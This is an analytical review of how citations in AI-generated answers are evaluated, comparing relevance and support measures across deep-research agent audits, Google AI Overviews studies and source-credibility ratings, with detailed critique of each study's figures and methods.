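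The low agreement is less damaging than it looks, because confusing "neutral" with "not relevant" doesn't change the support rate. Confusing "neutral" with "supports" does change it, but removing the "neutral" label wouldn't make those abstracts any easier to judge. The published shares don't show which confusion was more common, but a table of the clinicians' individual votes would.

Separate labels help whoever has to fix the system. Of every 100 citations in the keyword run, roughly 29 supported the claim, 1 contradicted it, 43 were neutral and 26 were off topic. (These figures are approximate because BioGen counts documents for relevance and citations for support.) Removing every off-topic page would therefore leave most of the failures in place. A supported-or-not label would show only that 71 citations failed, and would hide how closely Llama 3.3's support rates follow relevance.

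Evaluators could get most of this benefit more cheaply by dividing the work. Experts would decide only whether a source supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A less expensive assessor, or a program that measures relevance, could then sort the "neither" group into on-topic and off-topic sources. Sorting mistakes would not affect the support rate. Anyone who wants a simpler score can merge the groups afterwards without rereading the sources.

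## Deep-research reports whose sources are relevant but do not support the claims

*Deep-research agents* are AI systems that search the web many times and then write a long report with links to what they found. Few people could afford to have experts judge these reports the way BioGen's did. In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC automated the judgments of both relevance and support. In the reports they tested, nearly all the links worked and most led to a page on the right subject. But for many of the models, about half of those pages didn't support the sentence that cited them.

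### How the program judges a report

The agent writes its report in Markdown, a plain-text format that marks links in a standard way. A parser, which uses no AI, finds the links and footnotes, splits the text into sentences and matches them with citations. When a passage has a single citation at the end, the parser assigns that citation to every uncited sentence earlier in the passage.

The program then fetches each cited page and runs three checks:

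- *Link Works* records whether the page opens.
- *Relevant Content* gives a language model the sentence and the first 5,000 characters of the page, and asks whether they are on the same topic.
- *Fact Check* has a language model compare the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. The score is 1 if the page supports them, and 0 if it contradicts them, lacks them or leaves the judge uncertain.

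*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, gives the example of a report that describes a Taylor series as a finite sum of terms and cites a calculus textbook. The textbook passes the relevance check because it covers Taylor series, but it fails the support check because it defines them as infinite sums.

### Scores for 14 models

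Onweller and colleagues ran 14 models as research agents. These are five of the eleven commercial ones:

| Model | Link works | Relevant | Supported | Relevant minus supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 18.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 46.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% | 22.2 points |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 48.5 points |
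| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 32.2 points |

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 differ by 2 points on relevance but by 29 points on support. Relevance varies little because the search tools have already selected relevant sources. Across the eleven commercial models, Kendall's tau between the relevance and support rankings is only 0.42, so about three in ten pairs of models are ordered differently by the two measures. For example, GPT-5.4 scores higher than Haiku 4.5 on relevance but 21 points lower on support.

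The researchers also noticed that models with more citations tended to have a smaller share of their claims supported by the cited sources. GPT-5 Mini wrote 1,272 statements with citations, the most of the eleven models, and had the lowest support rate. The researchers suspect that a model mixes up its sources when it has to combine too many.

### What happened when the agents searched more

To test this, they limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls, which are requests to search the web or open a page. The table shows five of the seven settings.

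| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: relevant | GPT-5.4: supported | Claude Opus 4.6: relevant | Claude Opus 4.6: supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 96.5% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 37.2% | 100.0% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

Relevance stayed above 92 percent throughout, while support fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Opus 4.6. The average drop of about 42% given in the paper is in percentage points, the mean of 62 and 22. In relative terms, support fell by 79 percent for GPT-5.4 and 28 percent for Opus 4.6.

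GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, 9 points between 10 and 100, and 20 points between 100 and 150. The size of the overall drop therefore depends heavily on the starting figure, which may rest on very few citations. The paper gives no counts for this test, but 78.6 percent could be 11 out of 14, and 80.0 percent could be 4 out of 5. If GPT-5.4 had only 14 citations at two calls, its true support rate there could be anywhere from about 52 to 92 percent.

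Even so, chance can't explain GPT-5.4's whole decline. Its two percentages at 150 calls are only possible with at least 120 citations, so the 17 percent figure is fairly reliable, and it is far below 52 percent. The decline for Opus 4.6 is less certain. Its first and last figures could come from samples of only 5 and 19 citations, which could easily differ this much by chance. However, its support rate fell at almost every step, which would be unlikely by chance.

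The main comparison may also have used fewer questions than reported. Onweller and colleagues say they used 130 research questions, but every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth. Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 83.3 percent of questions, which matches 25 out of 30 but no whole number out of 130. If each model answered only 30 questions, a few bad reports could shift its score noticeably. That would make the ranking of models less certain, but it wouldn't bias the results toward relevance over support.

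### Rules that could widen the gap

Other features of the program, perhaps most importantly its rule for shared citations, lower support scores while leaving relevance scores almost unchanged. In an invented example, a model writes ten sentences with one citation each, and eight of the cited pages support their sentences, so the support rate is 80 percent. In a longer report, the model writes ten passages of three sentences, with one citation at the end of each passage. Eight of the pages support the sentence they follow, and the other 20 sentences have no source. The program still assigns those 20 sentences to the ten pages, so it reports a support rate of 8 out of 30, or 27 percent. Relevance is 100 percent in both reports because the sentences in each passage share a subject.

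Two-thirds of the sentences in the longer report lack a source. That is a fault, but a different one from citing a page that doesn't support the claim, and the score combines the two. Onweller and colleagues don't say how many sentences each citation covered, so deeper searching may have produced worse citations or just longer passages between them.

The program also checks each citation separately. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) warns that this can underestimate accuracy when a claim combines several sources, because no single page covers all of it. An agent that has opened 100 pages has more sources to combine than one that has opened two, so this error could also grow with search depth.

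The pass-or-fail scale is another problem, because many citations support a claim only partially. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) had agents built on three open-weight models answer unsolved biomedical questions and used a language model to judge their citations. The judge found full support in 37.4 percent of citations, partial support in 46.7 percent, and the wrong paper in 15.9 percent. A pass-or-fail judge would report 37 percent support if it counted partial support as a failure and 84 percent if it counted it as a pass. Onweller and colleagues give no rule for partial support, and their judge also had to fail any sentence it was uncertain about.

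The paper mentions the 5,000-character cut only for the relevance check, so it is unclear how much of each page the support judge read. If the same cut applied to both checks, it would have biased the comparison, because the first 800 words or so usually show what a page is about, while the figure that supports a claim may come much later. The judge would then have marked the fact as missing even though the full page contained it.

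*CompareDR* (2026) handles missing text better. Its judge can label a citation supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material or not cited, and is instructed not to count failure to obtain a page as contradiction.

### How strict the judge was

Onweller and colleagues calibrated the support check by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report how often the reviewers agreed with it. Leung and colleagues later tested eight models as judges in the same pipeline. They took a report on 25 subjects and planted errors in about 60 percent of its cited claims. Six models labelled the resulting 624 claim-citation pairs, and a person reviewed every label.

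The judges caught most planted errors, from about 86 percent of the subtlest to nearly all of the most obvious. Their main weakness was that they wrongly rejected 18 to 47 percent of the citations that supported their claims, depending on the model.

Errors of this size could make the reported support rates far too low. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18 percent of the supported citations and, judging by its published scores, accepted about 14 percent of the unsupported ones. If the original judge erred at those rates, GPT-5.4's true support rate would be about 50 percent, close to the reported 47.7. GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47 percent of the supported citations and accepted about 2 percent of the unsupported ones. At those error rates, the true support rate would be about 90 percent. But the original judge can't have been that strict with every model, because a judge that rejects 47 percent of supported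 citations could not have given Opus 4.5 a score of 76.8 percent.

The labels in this test may also be strict. About 40 percent of the claims had no planted error, yet only 18.4 percent of the pairs counted as supported, so many claims without planted errors must have failed. The other possible explanation is that the model that wrote the original report cited badly.

A flaw in the relevance check probably makes the gap smaller. Under the relevance instructions that Leung and colleagues publish, judges consider, among other things, whether the page provides "supporting information" for the claim. This mixes support into relevance, and the judges often disagreed about pages that covered the right topic but contradicted the claim. If the original study used the same wording, some on-topic pages that should have passed the relevance check failed it.

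Better rules and a better judge would probably not close the whole gap between relevance and support. At BioGen, where human experts judged both, the GPT-5 run still had a gap of 25 points. The program also applied the same rules to every model, so the rules don't easily explain why Opus 4.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 29 points, unless the two models place their citations differently.

A plausible reason for support to fall as agents search more is that an agent that opens many pages may have room for only a little of each. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a small research agent cited more accurately when it could see more of each source, with support rising from 45 to 58 percent.

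### What other audits found

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) separate missing citations from invented claims. They studied three open-source systems in which several AI agents pass notes to an *orchestrator*, the agent that writes the final report. For each faulty sentence, they traced the notes back to the agent that introduced the error. They used the copies of web pages saved by the system, which avoids problems with paywalls and pages that have since changed.

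| System | Citation recall | Share of errors that were unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% |

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most of the faulty sentences matched the notes the agent had received, but their citations were missing or incomplete, or the notes had no source. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of web pages. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, typically invented a precise statistic and cited a page that didn't contain it. A score that measures only support would make all three systems look bad without showing that they need different fixes.

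The recall figures come from only 20 questions. On 50 questions, AI-Q's recall was 64.5 percent and its citation precision was 87.6 percent. When the orchestrator was told not to use information without citations, recall was 69.6 percent and precision was 91.0 percent. The standard errors on recall were 3 to 4 points, so the gain in recall could be due to chance. The automatic verdicts matched human verdicts on 76 percent of 50 sentences, with a kappa of 0.62, compared with a kappa of 0.71 between two people.

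*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared every statement in a report with every source the report listed. This can show when a listed source supports a statement but the agent cited a different one. In August 2025, GPT-5's deep-research mode had the highest citation accuracy, at 79.1 percent. The paper gives Google's Gemini 50.3 percent in the results table but 40.3 percent in the text.

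The figures for Perplexity's agent are hard to reconcile. They imply about six citations per report, of which three or four were accurate, yet 97.5 percent of its relevant statements had no support from any listed source. For both to be true, nearly all the accurate citations would have to be attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question. The judge's support verdicts also correlated only moderately with human verdicts (0.62 on 100 examples).

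Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, judge separately whether a cited work exists and whether it contains what the model attributes to it. In one of their examples, an answer describes the SimpleQA test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge" and correctly cites the SimpleQA paper, but that paper requires answers that don't change over time. About 30 percent of claims from Claude Opus 4.5 with web search failed, which is not far from the 23 percent of its citations that failed in Onweller and colleagues' test, although Fan and colleagues also count invented references and coding errors. Their judge agreed with people on content 88 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time.

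The audits use different questions, judges and definitions of a failed citation, so readers can't rank systems by comparing percentages across audits. All of them found that citations to real pages often don't support the text.

### References that do not exist

A link can also lead nowhere because the model made it up. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the output of ten systems for such links. When a link failed, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed it as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't.

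Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent of links failed and 3 to 13 percent appeared to be invented. About 10.7 percent of the two deep-research agents' combined links appeared to be invented, compared with 4.8 percent for eight models with ordinary web search. Google's agent raised the combined rate because it supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links and had a rate of 13.3 percent. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5 percent, lower than six of the eight search models, so deep research doesn't necessarily produce more invented links. Some links classed as invented may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

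Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links and let them revise their answers, the share of failing links fell below 1 percent. But the test measured only whether pages existed, and a model can replace a dead link with a working page that does not support the claim.

Jeong's results show that a working link is weak evidence that a citation is correct. Fewer than 1 percent of the 4,863 citations in that study failed to lead to a real paper, but about 16 percent led to the wrong one (10.6 percent according to a second judge). One answer gave a roughly correct figure for the effectiveness of a COVID-19 vaccine but cited an eye study that never mentions vaccines, a mistake that a relevance check would catch.

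### Newer models

All the models Onweller and colleagues tested are now old, and results for their successors are scattered and use other measures. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports citation faithfulness scores on scientific questions of 0.417 for GPT-5.5 and 0.528 for Claude Opus 4.7. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) report that GPT-5.5's references become easier to verify when it reasons for longer. Fan and colleagues found that reasoning reduced unsupported claims in earlier models, but that more reasoning effort did not always reduce them further.

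*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) asked six systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, whether anyone had already studied a research question, using 40 questions from newly accepted papers. The systems cited related work, and in 43 cases they described a paper as answering the question completely or almost completely. An independent check found that 34 of those 43 papers left several key parts unanswered. One model told the user that others had substantially studied the question, but the paper it cited had tested different privacy settings with much more data about each user.

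The 34 out of 43 covers only the boldest claims about papers close to the question, so it is not a general error rate. But relevance is easy to mistake for support in these cases, and the newest models still did so often. When Zyskind asked the same models to check each paper separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. In a larger set of constructed questions, three of the models rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. The models could usually identify when a paper didn't support a claim, but they didn't apply that check when writing an ordinary answer. A separate check before the user sees the answer could therefore remove many of these errors.

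### Whether users reward bad citations

Developers would have a strong reason to add such a check if users preferred answers with better citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people comparing two anonymous answers from models with web search. Voters tended to prefer the answer with more citations.

The researchers then had a language model label the citations in about 780 conversations as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting, and estimated how each kind was associated with winning votes. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. With a typical lead in either kind, an answer would have about a 57 percent chance of winning an otherwise even contest. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

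The label "irrelevant" is misleading here. The judge's instructions limited it to pages "completely irrelevant" to the claim and, as in the TREC RAG Track, included no label for pages that were on topic but lacked evidence. When the researchers read some of the citations labelled irrelevant, they found loosely related sources and claims that differed slightly from what the page said. Many of the cited pages were probably on topic, so the study can't show whether users would also reward links to unrelated pages.

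The result is also only a correlation. Users also liked longer answers, and an answer with many weak citations may win because it covers more material. The study doesn't establish how many voters opened the links. Those who didn't couldn't have told a supporting page from one that merely looked relevant. Still, a developer who trains a model on votes like these could reward extra citations whether or not they support the claims.

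## Google AI Overviews: credibility of sources and support for claims measured apart

Unlike research agents, which people choose to use, Google's AI Overviews appear above ordinary search results without anyone asking for them. Google says that more than 2 billion people see them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) scores the credibility of the websites that overviews cite and separately checks whether the cited pages support each claim. It concludes that credibility and support are largely independent.

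### From 55,393 searches to 98,020 claims

Every day for 40 days in March and April 2026, the researchers collected trending US searches on 19 topics and ran them on Google in a browser with no search history. Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7 percent) produced an overview. A program saved each overview, the pages it cited (typically about eight) and the other first-page results.

Grok 4.1 Fast, a language model from xAI, split the overviews into single factual claims and rewrote each claim to make sense on its own. It then labelled each overview's claims, using the text of the cited pages. This produced 98,020 labels across 7,491 overviews. The other 92 overviews had no checkable claims or cited only social media, which the program did not read.

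Trending searches aren't typical of what people ask Google. Sports and entertainment account for more than half of the overviews, and only 74 are about health.

### Five labels for support

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page supports the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |
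| Incorrect | The pages contradict the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count the first two labels as supported and the other three as failures, which gives a failure rate of 11.0 percent.

None of the labels records whether the cited pages were relevant. One overview said tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticket seller. The cited pages named other places to buy tickets but not AXS, so the claim was labeled "omitted". These pages were relevant but didn't support the claim, which would have got the same label if they had nothing to do with Coachella. The study therefore can't show how many omitted claims had relevant sources.

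Some of the "vague" claims also seem to cite pages that are on topic but don't support them. The model's instructions give the example of a claim that the iPhone 16 has an improved camera, citing a page that mentions only "several hardware upgrades" to Apple's latest phone. A reader could believe the page and still doubt the claim about the camera. In an example from the data, an overview said the 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m., but the page that gave this time was about the 2025 ceremony. Counting every vague claim as a failure would raise the rate from 11.0 to 15.4 percent, which is probably too strict, since some of these claims may be reasonable inferences from their sources.

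The 11 percent figure is a share of claims, although Popular Science reported it as a share of "results". Every claim was supported in 42 percent of the overviews, so the other 58 percent contained at least one unsupported claim. The 58 percent figure is easier to reconcile with the Miami Herald's reported figure of more than half, because both count whole answers.

### Checking a claim against every cited page

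Xu and colleagues pass a claim if any of the overview's pages supports it, even if the link beside the claim leads to a different page. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of chatbots' claims had support only from a page cited elsewhere in the same answer. Xu and colleagues' method would pass those claims, but checking each citation separately would fail them. Their 11 percent failure rate therefore can't be compared with the higher rates that Onweller and colleagues found by checking each citation separately.

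The method is stricter in one respect, because a claim fails if sources conflict on it. One overview described *Good Grief* as Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a feature director. A Netflix page gave the year as 2024 and The Hollywood Reporter gave it as 2023, so the claim was counted as ambiguous and failed. A check of the Netflix citation alone would have passed it. But only 1.4 percent of claims were ambiguous, so the method is probably more lenient overall.

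Evaluators can check all the pages to learn whether the overview had evidence for what it said, or check each citation to learn whether a reader who clicks the link will find that evidence without opening seven other pages.

### How far the 11 percent could move

About 14 percent of the citations led to social media and video sites, whose pages the program didn't read. Some claims labelled "omitted" may have had support there. The researchers counted 5,658 incorrect or omitted claims in overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all these claims, the failure rate would fall to about 5.3 percent.

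That bound is too generous under the study's own labels. If one page contradicts a claim and an unread page supports it, the sources conflict, so the claim should become "ambiguous" and still count as a failure. Only the omitted claims could become supported, which gives a rate of about 6.7 percent. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that unread pages contradict claims now counted as supported.

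Weather pages caused a smaller problem. Overviews reported live temperatures and forecasts, but the program sometimes saved the cited pages hours or days later, when the numbers had changed. Mostly for this reason, only 48 percent of claims on the climate topic counted as supported. But few of the overviews were about climate, and if those had the average number of claims, leaving them out would lower the overall failure rate only to about 10.3 percent.

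The researchers tested the checker by having two people re-label 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label. The checker was right on 98. Its two wrong verdicts, one "clear" and one "vague", were both too generous.

One error in 20 is compatible with a true error rate from about 0.1 to 25 percent. That uncertainty would hardly matter for a rare label, but 82,933 claims were labeled "clear". This table shows how the failure rate changes as each assumption is varied separately.

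| Assumption | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| As reported | 11.0% |
| Unread pages support all the omitted and incorrect claims they could | 5.3% |
| Unread pages support only the omitted claims | 6.7% |
| "Vague" claims are failures | 15.4% |
| 5 percent of "clear" claims are really failures | 15.3% |
| 25 percent of "clear" claims are really failures | about 32% |

The last row is an extreme case, because a claim wrongly labelled "clear" might only deserve "vague", which wouldn't change the failure rate. But the test was too small to rule out a rate much higher than 11 percent. If people had re-labelled 400 clear claims and found the same 5 percent error rate, the range for that error rate would have been about 3 to 8 percent.

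The perfect score on "omitted" claims is also hard to interpret. The people re-labelled each claim using the pages the checker had matched to it, but the checker was instructed to match no pages to omitted claims. Unless the people searched all the cited pages themselves, they couldn't have found a supporting passage that the checker had missed.

In a separate test, the model extracted only 83 percent of the facts in a sample of overviews. Nobody knows how often the facts it missed had support.

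### What the credibility score measures

Xu and colleagues measured credibility with PC1, a set of scores from 0 to 1 for 11,520 websites. Lin and colleagues built it in 2023 by statistically combining several sets of expert and crowd ratings of news sites into the single scale that best captures what the ratings have in common. Reuters scores 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407.

The sites cited in overviews average 0.732, compared with 0.611 for first-page results (0.645 in an earlier version of the paper). But the advantage disappears or reverses in a comparison with only the top few results. People tend to read from the top, so those are probably the pages they would have opened without an overview. The higher average therefore doesn't show that overviews lead people to better sources than they would otherwise have read.

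The average also leaves out many sources, since only about 60 percent of the overviews' citations led to a site with a score. The researchers say that the unscored sites are mostly of low credibility, but their example, nfl.com, is the official site of the National Football League and the best source for the date of the league's draft.

The researchers repeated the comparison with three other sets of ratings, keeping only the sites in each set that PC1 also covered.

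| Sites included | Score used | Overviews | First page | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by PC1 and Media Bias/Fact Check | PC1 | 0.742 | 0.608 | +0.133 |
| | Media Bias/Fact Check | 0.696 | 0.590 | +0.106 |
| Covered by PC1 and Lasser | PC1 | 0.835 | 0.827 | +0.008 |
| | Lasser | 0.886 | 0.874 | +0.013 |
| Covered by PC1 and Burdisso | PC1 | 0.791 | 0.786 | +0.005 |
| | Burdisso | 0.669 | 0.677 | −0.007 |

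Media Bias/Fact Check is a website that rates news outlets. Its ratings and the Lasser set share underlying data with PC1, so their agreement with PC1 is weak confirmation. The Burdisso scores are more independent because they come from the links between news sites, and they show no significant difference.

In the PC1 rows, the same score gives a gap of 0.133 on one group of sites and 0.008 or less on the other two, so which sites have a rating matters far more here than who rated them. A likely explanation is that overviews cite much less social media than the first page shows, and that the gap nearly disappears when the comparison covers mainly news sites.

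### Do credible sources support claims better?

The paper's abstract says that source quality and support for claims are "largely independent". If so, Google couldn't reduce unsupported claims just by choosing better sites. But the published paper doesn't report a test of that independence. An earlier version gave a correlation of about 0.045 and referred readers to the section on claims, but that section didn't include the calculation or say whether the correlation was calculated across claims, overviews or topics.

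The published figures for topics, however, suggest that source credibility and support for claims are related. The five topics with the highest support rates (health, politics, science, business and hobbies) are all among the six with the most credible sources. If the two rankings were unrelated, this would happen about once in 1,900 times. Technology and shopping have some of the lowest support rates and some of the least credible sources, although live information explains part of their low support.

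This doesn't prove that a more credible page is more likely to support a claim. Google may take more care with health and politics, which would improve both the sources and the claims. Some topics may have more good writing to cite. Credibility and support could also rise together across topics while being unrelated within each topic.

A better test would compare overviews on the same topic to see whether those with more credible sources also have more of their claims supported. It would have to use each overview's average credibility, because an omitted claim has no matching page to score. The researchers have released their data, so others could run this test. Until someone does, it is plausible but unconfirmed that credibility and support are independent.

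### Support from credible and non-credible sources

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues combine the two measurements in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2026). They took 100 claims, most of them debunked by fact-checkers, and asked four chat assistants about each claim in six ways. Half of the prompts were written as if by a user who wanted to check the claim, and half as if by one who believed it.

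The researchers rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check. They then split each answer into claims and had a language model judge whether the cited pages supported each claim. The model also judged support from credible and non-credible pages separately.

| Assistant | Sources rated credible | Sources rated non-credible | Claims with any support | Claims with credible support | Claims with non-credible support |
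|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 86.0% | 81.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 71.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 84.5% | 75.5% | 1.4% |

Perplexity ranks first on both credibility and support, but the order of the other three assistants on one measure is reversed on the other. Qwen Chat ranks second on credibility and last on support, while GPT-5 ranks last on credibility and second on support, so an evaluator who measured only one property would choose between them based on which one it was. Four assistants are too few to show how credibility and support are related in general, but they do show that measuring one is not a substitute for measuring the other.

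Averages also hide some bad answers. Qwen Chat rarely cited a non-credible source, but in the answers where it did, those sources supported about 60 percent of the claims.

The support figures are uncertain. Llama 3.3 70B judged whether sources supported the claims, and Vykopal and colleagues report no human check of its verdicts. At BioGen, Llama 3.3 accepted far more citations as support than the experts did. The figures for Qwen Chat are also inconsistent. In three of the five topics, the share of claims supported by a credible source was higher than the share supported by any source, by up to 3.5 percentage points. This should be impossible, because every claim in the first group also belongs in the second. Llama may have been given different passages when judging only credible pages, or the two averages may cover different answers.

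Most of GPT-5's sources outside the 71.4 percent were in a middle group that includes social media and sites with a mixed record. Only 2.0 percent had a non-credible rating. According to the paper, unrated sites were excluded, but its formula gives them a zero, like the middle group, so some unrated sites may have lowered the credibility figures.

### SourceBench

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of quality into one score. A language model rated 3,996 web pages from 12 systems on eight scales from 1 to 5. Three scales cover the content's relevance to the question, factual accuracy and neutrality. The other five cover freshness, the author, the owner, the site's reputation, and layout, including advertising.

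SourceBench does not check whether a page supports the claims in the answer. The specialists' review of Drug X could score close to 5 on every scale even if a model cited it for a figure the review doesn't contain. SourceBench deliberately leaves out the answer to measure source quality alone, but its score still mixes relevance with credibility.

That mixture hides differences between systems. GPT-5 has the highest overall score, at 89.1 out of 100, but ranks only sixth for relevance, just behind ordinary Google search. Gensee, a search tool, has the highest relevance but a much lower score for the accountability of site owners.

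The ratings have other problems. Two graduate students graded 45 pages by hand, and the researchers used the same 45 pages to tune the model and to measure its accuracy. The researchers say its scores stayed within half a point of the students' on every scale, but their results show an average error of 0.91 for freshness. The instructions give every government and university site the top score for reputation, regardless of the page's content. One of the researchers works for Gensee, which came third.

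Jin and colleagues conclude that source quality strongly affects answer quality, though their evidence is thin. On one set of reasoning questions, GPT-4o ranked fourth of nine systems on source score but last on correct answers.

### Whether an evaluation should score credibility

When evaluators score only support, two people can settle a disagreement by rereading the claim and the cited page. But a false claim passes if the cited page supports it, which AIS allows by design. On questions about the war in Ukraine, Vykopal and colleagues counted 129 disinformation sources among the assistants' citations, about three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. An answer that accurately repeated one of these sources would get a perfect support score.

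Readers can't be relied on to catch this. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes studies in which people often didn't check linked sources, and another in which including sources made people more confident in an answer. If few readers check the source, someone else has to judge whether it is credible.

One objection is that a rating agency's opinions would then decide which assistants look good. Vykopal and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings contain judgments about reliability and politics that may reflect regional or cultural bias. This could matter for local claims, where 81 percent of Perplexity's claims had some support but only 67 percent had support from a credible source. Its local sources may have been worse, or the raters may never have looked at them. Training a system to improve this score could therefore make it favour large, well-known outlets over an accurate small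 local paper.

The disagreement between raters may be less serious than it sounds, since the study that produced PC1 found that different sets of ratings for news sites correspond closely. The harder problem is that these ratings apply to whole sites, while a source's credibility can depend on what an answer cites it for. GPT-5 cited the Russian foreign ministry's website 18 times, more than any other low-rated site. That website is a poor source on who started the war but an excellent one on what the ministry has said. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, also notes that an answer may use a source negatively, for example by citing a false report to refute it. Such a citation still lowers the assistant's credibility rate.

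Site ratings are also of little use when most of the evidence comes from one site. All of BioGen's abstracts come from PubMed, so a sound trial and a badly run one would get the same score. A site's rating may not reflect who or what wrote a particular page, either. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) collected the pages that four AI search engines cited in answers to 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection program flagged about 16 percent of them as AI-generated, though detectors make mistakes and AI-generated pages can be accurate.

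Credibility seems worth scoring where propaganda or dangerous advice is likely, as long as it is scored separately from support. The evaluator should name the ratings used and report how many sources were unrated. Unrated sources need their own category because giving them a low score treats a gap in the ratings as a fault in the source. For medical claims, a specialist would have to judge the study itself.
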